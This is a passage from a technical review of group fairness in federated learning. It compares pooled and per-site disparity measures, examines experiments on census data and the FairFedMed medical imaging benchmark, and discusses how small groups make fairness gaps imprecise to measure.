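The unique part is information about the group that the prediction carries and the site does not. The redundant part is information that either the prediction or the site would supply. The masked part appears only to someone who knows both. All three are zero or more, and each has an extreme case in a story about two banks that use one loan model:

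- **Unique, 1 bit.** Both banks have the same mix of men and women, and the model approves every man and no woman at either. The pooled and site disparities are both 1 bit.
- **Redundant, 0.53 bits.** One bank's customers are 90% women and the other's are 90% men. The model rejects everyone at the first and approves everyone at the second. The site disparity is zero and the pooled disparity is 0.53 bits.
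- **Masked, 1 bit.** Both banks have the same mix, and the model approves only men at one and only women at the other. The pooled disparity is zero and the site disparity is 1 bit.

In the second and third stories, women at one bank get a different answer from women at the other, as the derivation above requires.

Four theorems follow from the two equations.

1. As long as the redundant part is above zero, the pooled disparity is above zero, even if the site disparity falls to nothing.
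2. As long as the masked part is above zero, there is some site disparity, even if the pooled disparity is nil.
3. Removing all site disparity also removes the pooled disparity if, and only if, the redundant part is zero. Equal group proportions at every site guarantee this.
4. The site disparity cannot exceed the pooled disparity if, and only if, the masked part is zero. It is enough that the site reveals nothing more about a person's group to someone who already knows the prediction.

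The first two follow by subtraction. With no site disparity, the unique part must be zero, so any remaining pooled disparity is redundant. The third is the most useful for simulations because a researcher can set the group proportions, which a real hospital mostly cannot do. Hamman and Dutta consider making the model's positive rate the same at every site, and show that this guarantees a zero redundant part only if the masked part is zero too. Equalizing the rates also lowers accuracy when the outcome is more common at some sites than at others.

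### Why bits and percentage points can tell different stories

Mutual information depends on the group mix as well as on the gap. At a site where 90% of patients are women, there is little uncertainty about a patient's gender for the prediction to remove. Suppose a researcher divides the 2,000 patients at random within each gender, again with 900 women and 100 men at site A and the reverse at site B. The expected gap is 32 points at both sites and in the pool, but the site disparity is only 0.029 bits, against 0.079 in the pool.

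Hamman and Dutta's own bound reflects this. They show that

gap ≤ √(0.5·I) / (2p(1 − p))

where I is the mutual information and p is the share of one group, either in the pool or at a site. The denominator shrinks as p moves away from one half, so the same number of bits is compatible with a larger gap. For the pool of 2,000 the bound is 40 points, and for the randomly filled site A it is 68, while the actual gap is 32 in both.

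The decomposition has the same property. Hamman and Dutta define the unique part as the smallest site disparity possible when the counts of group by prediction and the counts of group by site are both held fixed. The random division has the same counts as the division with zero site gaps, so its unique part is also zero. Its redundant part is therefore 0.079 bits and its masked part 0.029 bits. Measured in bits, the pooled and site disparities have no common part, although every rate gap is 32 points. A redundant or masked part above zero is therefore weak evidence that the pooled and site gaps differ in percentage points.

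### The experiment on Adult

Hamman and Dutta trained a small neural network with FedAvg on the census dataset Adult, with gender as the protected attribute. In one experiment, they divided the data between two sites of equal size and varied the share of women at the first. Women make up a third of the records, so the share at the first site determines the share at the second. The table shows five of their eight settings. For comparison, the last column adds a calculation that is not theirs. It gives the site disparity that would arise if the model flagged 8% of women and 26% of men at both sites, whatever the split.

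| Women at the two sites | Pooled disparity (bits) | Site disparity | Unique | Redundant | Masked | Site disparity if the rate gap never changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 56% | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.029 |
| 20% / 46% | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.034 |
| 33% / 33% | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.036 |
| 50% / 16% | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.039 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
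| 66% / 0% | 0.033 | 0.019 | 0.000 | 0.033 | 0.019 | 0.020 |

The pooled disparity stays between 0.033 and 0.041 bits, with no clear trend, and accuracy stays between 86.4% and 87.3%. But the decomposition changes completely, from all unique disparity with equal proportions to all redundant and masked disparity with strong skew. Hamman and Dutta take this as a sign that the pooled and site views increasingly disagree.

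The last column suggests a simpler explanation for the site figures. With a constant gap of 18 points, the growing gender imbalance at the sites would alone produce a fall in site disparity close to the reported one. In the last row, one site has essentially no women, so it contributes nothing to the site disparity. The experiment shows that even extreme gender skew between two sites hardly changed the pooled disparity of a FedAvg model, but it gives little reason to think that women at one site fared differently from women at the other.

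A separate test used one site that was 90% women and another that was 90% men. The pooled disparity was 0.043 bits and the site disparity was 0.0014 bits. The low site disparity is harder to explain, because under the same assumptions, dividing people at random within each gender would give a site disparity of about 0.015 bits. Either women at the two sites differed in some further way, or the sites did not apply the same model to similar people. The paper describes the split only by its gender proportions.

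The largest disagreement came when Hamman and Dutta deliberately gave the first site mostly high-earning men and low-earning women, and the second site the reverse. The site disparity rose to 0.176 bits, about five times its value under a random division, while the pooled disparity was 0.032 bits. An accurate model will predict high earnings mostly for men at the first site and mostly for women at the second, and much of this difference cancels when the sites are pooled.

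Hamman and Dutta also added a penalty for demographic disparity to each site's own training. With a random division, the penalty cut both the pooled and site disparities from 0.036 to 0.006 bits. With the 90% split, both rose, the pooled one from 0.043 to 0.063. With the income-based split, the pooled disparity rose from 0.032 to 0.042, while the site disparity fell from 0.176 to 0.094. They describe the penalty as worsening disparities in both skewed cases, but with the income-based split it nearly halved the site disparity, which it targeted. These are single figures for one dataset and one penalty strength, so the direction of each change matters more than its size.

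### Fair local models and a fair shared model

Some methods make each site's version of the model fair during training and rely on averaging to preserve that fairness. This can also fail because averaging several fair models produces a new model that was not itself trained to be fair. Makhija and colleagues trained on the Adult dataset with three sites and found that a fairness penalty at each site still left the global model unfair. When they chose the averaging weights to make the global model fair, the local models were still unfair. At one site they tracked, the fairness gap widened when the site received the global model, which they attribute to bias from the other sites' parameters.

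### The case for the site gap

Fairness definitions in this field often leave unclear who should benefit. Taik and colleagues found several papers that did not specify whether their fairness objective protects the participating institutions or the people they serve. Choosing between pooled and site gaps raises the same question at a finer level, because it determines which people a patient's treatment should be compared with.

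Cui, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Algorithmic Disparity and Performance Inconsistency in Federated Learning*, make the best-known argument for using the site gap. In their example, a hospital system trains a model to predict which COVID-19 patients will die. The hospitals have different mixes of race and gender, and each uses the model on its own patients, so the model has to be fair at each hospital. They think pooled fairness is unlikely to ensure this. Their method gives every site a "fairness budget", a ceiling on its gap, and then improves the model for the site where it performs worst.

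The argument for measuring fairness at each site is strong when a hospital's staff make the decisions and its patients have nowhere else to go. A woman whom the model misses at one hospital gains nothing if it misses men at another. Makhija and colleagues describe a model that favours younger patients at one hospital and older patients at the other, so it looks fair on the pooled data but is unfair at both hospitals.

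Requiring parity at each site can reduce accuracy, though, if all sites must share a model. Lei, Gong and colleagues (2025) prove in *pFedFair* that the most accurate model satisfying demographic parity can differ between sites when the majority group differs, even if the relation between features and outcome is the same everywhere.

Suppose a company has two equally large branches, 20% of female applicants and 40% of male applicants at each are qualified, and the company can identify them perfectly. Demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates for women and men, then forces some wrong decisions. At a branch where 90% of applicants are women, accepting 20% of both groups causes the fewest errors. It turns away half of the qualified men and is wrong for 2% of all applicants, whereas accepting 40% of both would be wrong for 18%. At a branch where 90% of applicants are men, accepting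 40% of both causes the fewest errors. No single acceptance rate minimizes errors at both branches, so Lei and colleagues let each site adapt the shared model to meet its own fairness constraint.

In the same example, using the cheapest rule at each branch reduces the site gaps from 20 points to zero. But the company still accepts 22% of all women and 38% of all men, so the pooled gap falls only from 20 points to 16.

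### The case for the pooled gap

Ezzeldin and colleagues say the "end-goal" of fair federated learning is to close the pooled gap, so that the model does not discriminate against any group in the combined data. The best reason for this view is that segregation between sites can hide harm from all of them. Suppose the model detects 60% of ill patients, women and men alike, at a hospital with old scanners, and 90% at a hospital with new ones. If nine in ten ill women go to the first and nine in ten ill men to the second, the equal opportunity gap is zero at each hospital. Across the two, however, the model detects 63% of ill women and 87% of ill men, a difference that neither hospital can find in its own records.

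The case is weaker for demographic parity, because even a perfect model shows a gap when one group is ill more often. If 20% of patients at one hospital and 60% at the other are ill, a perfect model would divide the 2,000 patients exactly as in the example at the start.

The pooled gap is also more practical when some sites have only one sex. A site with only men has no gap to compute, so a rule that limits each site's gap has no effect there. Wang and colleagues penalise the pooled gap directly during training, so their method still works when one site has only women and another only men.

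Makhija and colleagues add that the pooled gap indicates how the model will behave at a new site. This is true only if the new site's patients resemble the pooled patients. In the 2,000-patient example, a new hospital that resembled either existing one would have no gap, regardless of the pooled gap.

### Enforcing both

In *LoGoFair*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a method built to reduce site gaps with one built to reduce the pooled gap. Each did much worse on the other's measure as the sites became more different. Several recent papers therefore treat the two gaps as separate constraints. In *FedFACT*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) set one limit on the pooled gap and another on the gap at each site. Their motivating example is again a hospital network, where they expect the pooled limit to help disadvantaged subgroups and the site limits to matter for local use and legal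 compliance.

Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* that the law requires a hospital network to be fair to everyone it serves. They cite the Health Equity and Accountability Act of 2022, which was a bill in Congress, not an enacted law.

Their measurements are more informative. They train a model with FedAvg, then adjust its predictions by group and site, randomly replacing some until the gaps are small enough. In one test, the model predicts public health insurance from US census data. The sites are the 50 states, and the attribute is race, recorded as white or non-white. The pooled and site gaps are both equal opportunity gaps in percentage points, and the site gap is averaged over the states.

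| What the method limits | Average site gap | Pooled gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (FedAvg) | 10.3 | 6.2 | 77.8% |
| Pooled gap only | 16.3 | 0.1 | 76.6% |
| Site gaps only | 4.8 | 2.0 | 76.5% |
| Both | 4.1 | 0.1 | 76.4% |

Removing only the pooled gap made the average state less fair than making no correction. States are a natural partition, so people of the same race can differ between them, and the pooled and site gaps can therefore diverge. Limiting only the site gaps helped with both here, and adding the pooled limit caused almost no further loss of accuracy.

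The results were less favorable on a set of skin images with four diagnoses. Duan and colleagues divided the images into five sites by age and measured equalized odds by gender. Limiting site gaps alone cut the average site gap from 42 points to 12, but the pooled gap only from 20 to 16. Limiting both cut the pooled gap to 6, and accuracy fell from 75.4% to 69.4%.

Duan and colleagues then varied the gender mix across five sites built from the same images. The sites were all 40% female in the first version, ranged from 20% to 60% in the second, and from 10% to 90% in the third. With the site gaps held to 5 points, they tightened the limit on the pooled gap from 30 points to 5 and measured how far accuracy fell relative to its starting value. It did not fall with equal proportions, but fell by 0.4% with moderate skew and 2.5% with strong skew. The result for equal proportions is what one would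 expect from Hamman and Dutta's third theorem, since such sites need little more to achieve pooled fairness once each site is fair.

Removing both pooled and site-level disparity can reduce accuracy much more when the skew between sites is strong. Hamman and Dutta calculated that, on a synthetic dataset with a 90% split, no model free of both disparities could exceed 64% accuracy.

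## A medical benchmark built with shifted group proportions

Most of the splits described so far use census or court records. Li and colleagues built FairFedMed to study group fairness on medical images. One part, FairFedMed-Oph, divides one eye hospital's patients into three artificial sites with different group proportions. The other, FairFedMed-Chest, treats two collections of chest X-rays from different institutions as two sites.

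### The patients and the glaucoma label

FairFedMed-Oph contains data from 16,681 patients who received care at Massachusetts Eye and Ear, a large eye hospital in Boston, between 2010 and 2022. For each patient, it includes a fundus image and an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan of one eye, both taken at the last visit with the same type of device. The fundus image is a flat picture of the back of the eye, and the OCT scan shows the retina in depth as a stack of 128 cross-sections. Li and colleagues left out scans with a weak signal but kept many images with minor defects, because clinics produce such images every day.

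The glaucoma label comes from a different test, the visual field test, which maps how well each part of the eye's field of view can see. A patient counts as positive if a reliable test shows an average loss of more than 3 decibels and abnormal results on two further measures. By this rule, 49% of the patients have glaucoma, far more than in the general population, as expected at a specialist hospital. Because the same rule applies to every patient, the artificial sites cannot differ in how they diagnose the disease.

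The dataset records age, gender, race, ethnicity, preferred language and marital status. Women make up 57% of the patients. By race, 76.9% are White, 14.7% Black and 8.4% Asian. Only 3.7% are Hispanic, and 1.6% prefer Spanish.

### Three artificial sites of similar size

Li and colleagues calculated the demographic make-up of the whole dataset, then drew three sites by "controlled random sampling". The sites have similar numbers of patients, but their proportions of gender, race, language and ethnicity differ slightly from the overall mix. Li and colleagues wanted the split to be realistic, since hospitals in different places serve different populations. Each site uses 70% of its patients for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

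The sites are similar in size, which avoids one of the problems with Dirichlet splits. FedAvg gives each site about a third of the weight, so no site dominates the shared model as the largest one did in the Adult split at α = 0.1. However, the skew is mild. A chart shows the group proportions at each site, but there is no concentration parameter to vary and no divergence score.

As an invented example of what "slight" could mean, the three sites might be 72%, 77% and 82% White. The index of dissimilarity between White and other patients would then be about 0.09, half that of the Adult split at α = 10. By the bound given earlier, if the model flagged patients at one site 10 percentage points more often than at another, this much segregation would shift the pooled gap by less than one percentage point.

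Li and colleagues write that they wanted as much demographic diversity between sites as possible but that the White, English-speaking majority made this hard. That is true for language, since roughly 270 patients prefer Spanish and a site that received all of them would be only about 5% Spanish-speaking. It is less true for race, where the mild skew was mostly a choice. The dataset has about 2,450 Black patients and each site has about 5,560 patients, so one site could have been 44% Black and the other two could have had no Black patients.

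Shifting four attributes in the same three sites also makes it hard to tell which one matters. Language and ethnicity overlap, so a site with more Spanish speakers will usually have more Hispanic patients. Race can also affect a comparison by gender, because glaucoma is more common among Black Americans than White Americans. Women at a site with extra Black patients would tend to have more glaucoma than women elsewhere. A comparison by gender alone would show this as a within-group difference, although the sampling was meant to change only the group proportions.

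### Two real sites with equal prevalence

Li and colleagues built FairFedMed-Chest with 10,000 X-rays from each of two public collections, CheXpert from Stanford and MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital. The partition is natural because each collection serves as one site. They describe the CheXpert sample as having more White patients and more younger patients, and the MIMIC-CXR sample as having more Asian patients and more women. They sampled both collections so that 40.5% of the images at each site show disease.

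When prevalence is equal, neither site pushes the shared model towards flagging more patients merely because more of its own are ill. Any difference in the model's performance between the two sites must then come from something else, such as the patients, the images or the labels. Li and colleagues equalised prevalence to get this cleaner comparison. But hospitals do differ in how many of their patients are ill, and a model for a real federation has to cope with that, so equalising prevalence also makes the simulation less realistic.

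Equalizing the overall illness rate across hospitals can also create differences within groups. Suppose that at each of two hospitals, 30% of patients under 60 and 50% of older patients are ill. If older patients make up 40% of the first hospital's patients and 60% of the second's, the overall illness rates are 38% and 42%. Sampling ill and healthy patients at different rates to bring both hospitals to 40.5% would leave 32% of younger patients ill at the first hospital and 29% at the second, although the rate was 30% at both before sampling. Real hospitals probably already have such differences, which this sampling can shrink or enlarge.

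### The methods compared

The benchmark compares six methods. FedAvg and FedHEAL train whole models, and FedHEAL updates parameters selectively to cope with differences between sites. The other four start from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and keep most of it frozen. In PromptFL, the sites train only the text prompt that describes the disease. FedOTP learns one prompt shared by all sites and another for each site. ViTAdapter adds small trainable modules to the image model. Li and colleagues designed the sixth method, FairLoRA, and ran the comparison with two image networks, ViT-B/16 and the older ResNet50.

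FairLoRA builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a large weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction to it. In FairLoRA the correction has three factors:

W = W₀ + U·S·V

With the ViT network, U has 12 columns, V has 12 rows, and S holds 12 numbers that set how strongly each column-and-row pair counts. All patients share U and V, but each demographic group has its own S. A training image from a Black patient updates U, V and the S for Black patients, but not the S of any other group. The server then averages U, V and each group's S across the sites. For a matrix of 768 by 768 weights, U and V have 18,432 numbers in total and each group's S has 12, so very little of the model is specific to one group.

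FairLoRA handles only one attribute at a time and normally requires the patient's group as an input at prediction time, so the same scan can get a different score if the recorded race changes. If the group is unknown, the model can mix the S factors according to each group's share of the population. With race as the attribute, this lowered overall AUC on OCT scans from 83.3% to 82.8%, and ES-AUC, a version of AUC that penalizes differences between groups, from 74.0% to 72.3%.

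Training ran for 50 passes over the data, and in each round a random two of the three sites updated the shared model. To test the effect of leaving one site out of each round, Li and colleagues trained FairLoRA on OCT scans with two sites per round and with all three, using ethnicity as the attribute. Overall AUC was 82.7% with three sites and 82.4% with two. With two sites, the AUC for Hispanic patients was two points lower and the demographic parity gap rose from 7.2 to 10.7 points, but the equal opportunity gap fell from 15.7 to 14.1. These differences are no larger than the run-to-run variation reported beside them.

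### Results by race

The table gives results for race on fundus images with the ViT network. Each cell shows the result for site 2 and then site 3, in percent or percentage points. FedOTP's results, not shown, were close to PromptFL's.

| Method | Overall AUC | ES-AUC | AUC, Black patients | AUC, White patients | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 74.6 / 74.2 | 65.7 / 68.5 | 78.6 / 73.3 | 71.9 / 71.2 | 23.5 / 19.4 |
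| FedHEAL | 75.1 / 75.9 | 66.3 / 67.8 | 79.6 / 76.3 | 71.5 / 68.2 | 21.4 / 22.8 |
| PromptFL | 72.6 / 74.7 | 68.0 / 71.3 | 70.1 / 73.2 | 73.1 / 75.0 | 15.0 / 9.7 |
| ViTAdapter | 75.5 / 74.5 | 67.7 / 66.7 | 70.8 / 68.2 | 77.1 / 75.3 | 17.7 / 17.3 |
| FairLoRA | 80.2 / 78.7 | 73.0 / 70.9 | 72.7 / 71.0 | 81.2 / 78.8 | 19.8 / 28.0 |

FairLoRA has the best overall AUC at both sites, but PromptFL has the smallest equal opportunity gap at both. ViTAdapter has the smallest demographic parity gap, 2.7 and 14.0 points at the two sites, compared with 18.0 and 27.4 for FairLoRA. At site 3, FairLoRA's equal opportunity gap is nearly three times PromptFL's, so Li and colleagues understate the difference when they describe FairLoRA's gaps as slightly higher than those of the prompt-based methods.

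FairLoRA's lead comes from White patients, for whom its AUC is 9.3 points higher than FedAvg's at site 2 and 7.6 points higher at site 3. For Black patients, its AUC is 5.9 and 2.3 points lower than FedAvg's at those sites. FedHEAL has the highest AUC for Black patients in the table.

Li and colleagues prefer ES-AUC to the gaps. FairLoRA has the highest ES-AUC at site 2 but is narrowly behind PromptFL at site 3. *FairVLM* (2026), a paper on fairness in vision-language models, replaces the overall AUC in the formula with the plain average of the group AUCs, so that small and large groups count equally. At site 3, that version gives PromptFL about 71.5 and FairLoRA 68.7, a lead of nearly three points, compared with less than half a point under the original formula. The method with the highest AUC for its worst-off group is also FairLoRA at site 2 (72.7) and PromptFL at site 3 (72.5).

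FairLoRA does better on the OCT scans. Its overall AUC is 82.8% at site 2 and 83.4% at site 3, and it has the highest ES-AUC at both. Its AUCs for Black patients are also higher, at 78.3% and 78.8%, compared with 71.5% and 72.6% under FedAvg. But FedHEAL has smaller equal opportunity gaps by race, at 12.2 and 4.7 points, compared with FairLoRA's 17.2 and 16.2.

The ranking of methods also changes with the attribute. For ethnicity on fundus images, FairLoRA has an equal opportunity gap of 9.4 points at site 2, compared with 27.6 for FedAvg. For gender, FedAvg has the smaller gaps, at 3.1 and 4.7 points compared with 7.3 and 8.1 for FairLoRA.

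FairLoRA's advantage is clearer on the chest X-rays. At the MIMIC-CXR site, its overall AUC by race is 84.2%, against 78.7% for PromptFL, and its equal opportunity gap is 6.4 points, against 21.1. The results by gender and age are closer. At that site, ViTAdapter has a slightly smaller equal opportunity gap than FairLoRA by gender, and FedOTP has a slightly smaller one by age. Li and colleagues conclude that the two-institution setting shows FairLoRA's strengths better than the simulated one. But the two settings also differ in disease, type of image and number of sites, and the chest results leave out FedAvg and FedHEAL, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of using real rather than simulated sites.

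### Reading the published figures

The benchmark's averages across sites are means of the three site results, although Li and colleagues label them as the performance of the global model. For FedAvg by language, for instance, the demographic parity gaps at the three sites are 37.2, 31.5 and 29.2 points, and the published average is 32.6. Chance errors tend to push an average of site gaps above the gap calculated from all the sites' patients together, and each site has only about 1,100 test patients, about 18 of whom prefer Spanish.

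Some numbers also look like copying errors. FedAvg's equal opportunity gaps by race at sites 2 and 3 are 23.5 and 19.4 points on both the fundus images and the OCT scans, although the AUCs differ. FedAvg's OCT gaps by language match FedHEAL's fundus gaps by race. The fundus figures are probably the originals, so FedAvg's OCT gaps by race and language are best ignored. The stated training, validation and testing shares for the chest data (80%, 10% and 20%) add up to 110%.

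FedAvg's overall AUC at site 2 also varies unexpectedly, from 74.6% in the results for race to 75.8% for language and 78.9% for ethnicity, although the reported variation between runs is a few tenths of a point. FedAvg does not use these attributes, overall AUC covers all groups together, and leaving out the few patients whose language or ethnicity is unknown should hardly matter. Perhaps the division into sites or the training run was different for each attribute. Either would make it risky to compare methods across attributes.

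### Federated training against local training

Li and colleagues also trained FairLoRA at each site on only that site's patients. Federated training did better than single-site training on overall AUC, ES-AUC and the group AUCs, by 1 to 3% on average. They attribute the gain to knowledge from the other sites, which helps the model generalize across demographic groups.

Sample size could explain the gain equally well. Each site has about 3,900 training patients, while the federation has about 11,700, and most models improve with three times as much data, regardless of who the extra patients are. An equally large gain on three sites with identical group proportions would point to sample size. A larger gain with skewed proportions would give the demographic explanation some support.

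Comparing the federated model with one trained on all the patients' records together would show how much accuracy is lost by keeping the sites apart, but Li and colleagues do not report this comparison. The review *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence* describes a study that did, for glaucoma detection on OCT scans from several countries. The AUC was 0.92 for the federated model and 0.94 for centralized training.

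### The missing control

Li and colleagues do not report results for an i.i.d. split of the same patients. Their FairFedMed-Oph results can therefore show which of six methods does best on one mildly skewed split of one hospital's patients, but not how much of any gap the skew caused. FedAvg's 23.5-point gap by race might have been just as large if the patients had been assigned to sites at random.

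Earlier evidence makes that likely. On census data, neither Ezzeldin and colleagues nor Hamman and Dutta found that skew changed FedAvg's pooled fairness much, and both tested much stronger skew than FairFedMed-Oph is likely to contain. The benchmark's gaps by race may come mostly from differences in how well the images reveal glaucoma in each group, the White majority in the training data, and chance in small test groups. A random split would have all three.

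The experiment that would settle this needs no new images or labels. A researcher could divide the 16,681 patients at random into three sites of the same size, rerun the six methods with the same settings, and repeat both the random and the skewed splits several times to see how much the results vary from one split to another. A third version, with the Black patients concentrated at one site, would show whether stronger skew changes the results.

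Li and colleagues give the make-up of the population as the dataset's main limitation, and dividing the data differently between sites would not fix it. The patients come mostly from an affluent urban area, and few are Asian, Hispanic or non-English speakers. The researchers plan to add data from other institutions, which would bring in more patients from these groups, as well as differences in scanners and diagnosis that a single hospital's records lack.

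## Measuring gaps when a site has few members of a group

A fairness gap can't be measured more precisely than the rate for the smaller group. Demographic skew leaves some sites with very few members of a group, and at those sites chance alone can make a fair model look unfair or hide a real difference. This problem occurs even with the mild skew in the glaucoma benchmark FairFedMed-Oph, because some of its groups were tiny before the data was split between sites.

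### The standard error of a gap

Suppose a model detects a share p₁ of the n₁ ill patients in one group and a share p₂ of the n₂ ill patients in another. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured gap and the true gap in the population that the patients represent:

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

When both groups are large, the measured gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors contains the true gap about 95% of the time. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the demographic parity gap and extends the result to other measures. n₁ and n₂ count everyone in each group for the demographic parity gap but only people who are ill for the equal opportunity gap, so the equal opportunity gap is usually measured less precisely.

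An uneven split between groups widens the margin of error on the measured gap, even if the total number of patients stays the same. Suppose a site tests its model on 200 ill patients and the model detects the illness in 80% of each group. The margin is ±11 percentage points with 100 patients in each group, ±18 with 180 in one and 20 in the other, and ±25 with 190 and 10.

A large site can have this problem too. In the α = 0.1 split of Adult that Ezzeldin and colleagues published, the largest site has only about 120 records from group 0. If the site keeps a fifth of its records for testing and 11% of the group have a positive label, its true positive rate for group 0 is calculated from two or three people.

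### Nine Spanish speakers

About 267 patients in FairFedMed-Oph prefer Spanish. The three test sets contain about 53 of them, or 18 per site if they are spread evenly. About half of all patients have glaucoma, so each site has about nine Spanish speakers with the disease to test on. A true positive rate of 80% measured on nine patients has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 9) = 0.133, and a 95% interval of about ±26 points. Each site already has roughly 500 English speakers with glaucoma, so adding more would hardly improve the precision of the gap.

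That interval runs from 54% to 106%. Its upper end is above 100%, which shows that the formula is unreliable with so few patients. It also fails if the model detects all nine, because the standard error is then zero. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for analysing model performance, uses the Wilson interval for rates, which never goes outside 0 to 100%. For seven patients detected out of nine it gives 45% to 94%, and for nine out of nine it gives 70% to 100%.

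Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian method when any of the counts is below 30. They start by treating all rates as equally plausible, update on the counts, draw many plausible values of the gap and report the middle 95%. For the single rate of seven out of nine, the same method gives an interval of 44% to 93%. A better formula makes the interval more accurate but not much narrower.

Measuring a true positive rate of 80% to within 5 points takes about 246 ill patients. FairFedMed-Oph contains only about 131 ill Spanish speakers, so no split of the dataset could measure their rate that precisely, even with all of them in the test set.

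The benchmark's results probably reflect these small numbers. Eight ill and nine healthy patients give a model 72 pairs to rank, so AUC moves in steps of 1.4 points. On the fundus images at site 3, Li and colleagues report an AUC of 83.3% for Spanish speakers with both PromptFL and FedOTP, with a variation of 0.0 between runs. On the OCT scans, PromptFL, FedOTP and FairLoRA all have an AUC of 87.5%, again with a variation of 0.0. The two AUCs equal 60/72 and 63/72.

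A tiny test group is an inferred explanation for the repeated values. Other small counts also fit, such as four ill and six healthy patients, and a copying error could produce identical numbers too. A tiny test group could also explain PromptFL's equal opportunity gap for language at site 3, which is 33.3 points on the fundus images and does not vary between runs. This would happen if the model always detected every ill patient in one small group and two-thirds of them in another.

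A few patients can also account for most of the penalty in ES-AUC. On the OCT scans at site 3, FedHEAL has an overall AUC of 75.4% for the language comparison but an ES-AUC of only 54.3%. The group differences in the penalty add up to 39 points, and 32 of them come from Spanish speakers, who have an AUC of 43.2% and probably make up fewer than 2% of the site's test patients.

Some groups are too small for a statistical test to detect any disparity. Ferrara and colleagues calculate how many members of a group a model must reject before the group's disadvantage is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the model rejects half of the whole population, it must reject at least nine members of a group of ten. If it rejects 90% of the population, the group must have at least 35 members, and the model must reject all of them. In a smaller group, even rejecting everyone would not produce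 a significant result, so a finding of "no significant gap" is not reassuring.

### When a site has no gap to report

If a site's test set has no ill women, the true positive rate for women is zero divided by zero, so the site's equal opportunity gap is undefined. The site can still have a demographic parity gap if its test set includes healthy women, because that gap counts all women, ill or healthy. With one ill woman, the equal opportunity gap is defined, but the true positive rate for women can only be 0% or 100%.

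If researchers count a site's undefined gap as zero, a federation looks fairer the more segregated it is. Leaving the site out of the average is better, but the average can then cover different sites in different splits, so researchers should also report how many sites they left out.

FairFed, the training method of Ezzeldin and colleagues, needs a value for every site, because it adjusts the averaging weights in each round. For site k, it calculates a distance

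Δₖ = | pooled gap − site gap |, or | site accuracy − overall accuracy | if the site gap is undefined

It then lowers the weight of sites whose distance is above average and raises the weight of the others. The substitution keeps the method running, but accuracy differences and fairness gaps are different quantities and may not be similar in size. Suppose two sites have distances of 20 and 16 points, and a site with only men has an accuracy 3 points from the overall figure. The average distance is 13 points, and with the default setting the three weights change by −0.07, −0.03 and +0.10 before rescaling, so the site with no information about women gains the most influence.

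Other studies set a minimum size. *HIV-PrivFed* (Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict HIV infection among men who have sex with men, treating each of 13 European cities as a site. It flags four cities as unstable because they have fewer than ten HIV-positive people in their test sets. It still reports results for these cities, with intervals, and gives summary figures both with and without them.

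### Computing the pooled gap from site counts

The pooled gap avoids most undefined values. Ezzeldin and colleagues write it as a sum of one term per site. In counts, the term for site k is

mₖ = (ill women detected at site k) / (all ill women) − (ill men detected at site k) / (all ill men)

where "all" means across every site. In an invented example with three sites, the calculation looks like this:

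| | Ill women detected | Ill men detected | Site gap (points) | Term mₖ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 32 of 40 | 45 of 50 | −10 | 64 − 22.5 = 41.5 |
| Site 2 | 4 of 10 | 72 of 90 | −40 | 8 − 36 = −28 |
| Site 3 | none | 33 of 60 | undefined | 0 − 16.5 = −16.5 |
| All sites | 36 of 50 | 150 of 200 | | −3 |

Secure aggregation lets the sites do this without revealing their own counts. Rahman and colleagues describe one version, in which pairs of sites add random masks that cancel in the sum. If site 1 adds 500 to its number and site 2 subtracts 500, the server receives two values that are meaningless individually but have the correct sum. The sites first use the protocol to add up their ill women and ill men. The server sends the totals back, each site calculates its term, and the sites use the protocol again to add up the terms.

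The terms have no meaning on their own. Site 1's term is strongly positive even though the model detects fewer women than men there, because the site has most of the ill women but only a quarter of the ill men.

The two defined site gaps average 25 points in size, while the pooled gap is 3 points. The average gives site 2's ten women the same weight as site 1's forty, and it leaves out site 3, where the model misses nearly half of the ill men.

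Chance also inflates an average of absolute site gaps, and the effect is large with groups this small. If a model detected exactly 80% of ill patients in both language groups, the measured gap between English and Spanish speakers at a FairFedMed-Oph site would have a standard error of about 13 points. The average absolute gap would be about 11 points by chance alone, or about 6 points with the three test sets combined.

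The server cannot calculate a standard error from the sum of the terms alone, because it needs each group's detection rate. If the sites submit separate counts of detected women and detected men, the server can calculate both rates, the gap and its interval. It still has access only to federation-wide totals.

### Why the largest gap is too large

With more than two groups, papers often report the highest group rate minus the lowest. Each measured rate is the true rate plus some error, and the highest and lowest rates are likely to belong to groups with large errors. The difference is therefore too big on average, even though each measured rate is right on average.

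Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, study six such summaries, including the difference between the highest and lowest rates, the largest deviation from the average and the variance across groups. For the variance, they derive the exact size of the error:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the group rates

They rely on simulation for the highest-minus-lowest difference. They divided 5,000 people into between 5 and 150 equal groups, and all six summaries overestimated the true disparity, with larger overestimates when there were more groups. For example, if a model is right for exactly 80% of every group, the expected difference between the highest and lowest measured accuracy is about 6 points with 10 groups of 500 and 28 points with 100 groups of 50.

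This makes comparisons between attributes misleading. If a model detected 80% of ill patients in every group at a FairFedMed-Oph site, the expected difference between the highest and lowest measured true positive rates would be about 15 points among English, Spanish and other speakers, but about 3 points between women and men. FedAvg's reported gender gap of 3.1 points at site 2 on the fundus images is about what such a model would show. Its language gaps of 38.9 points at site 2 and 33.7 points at site 3 are well above the level expected by chance, so they probably reflect some real difference.

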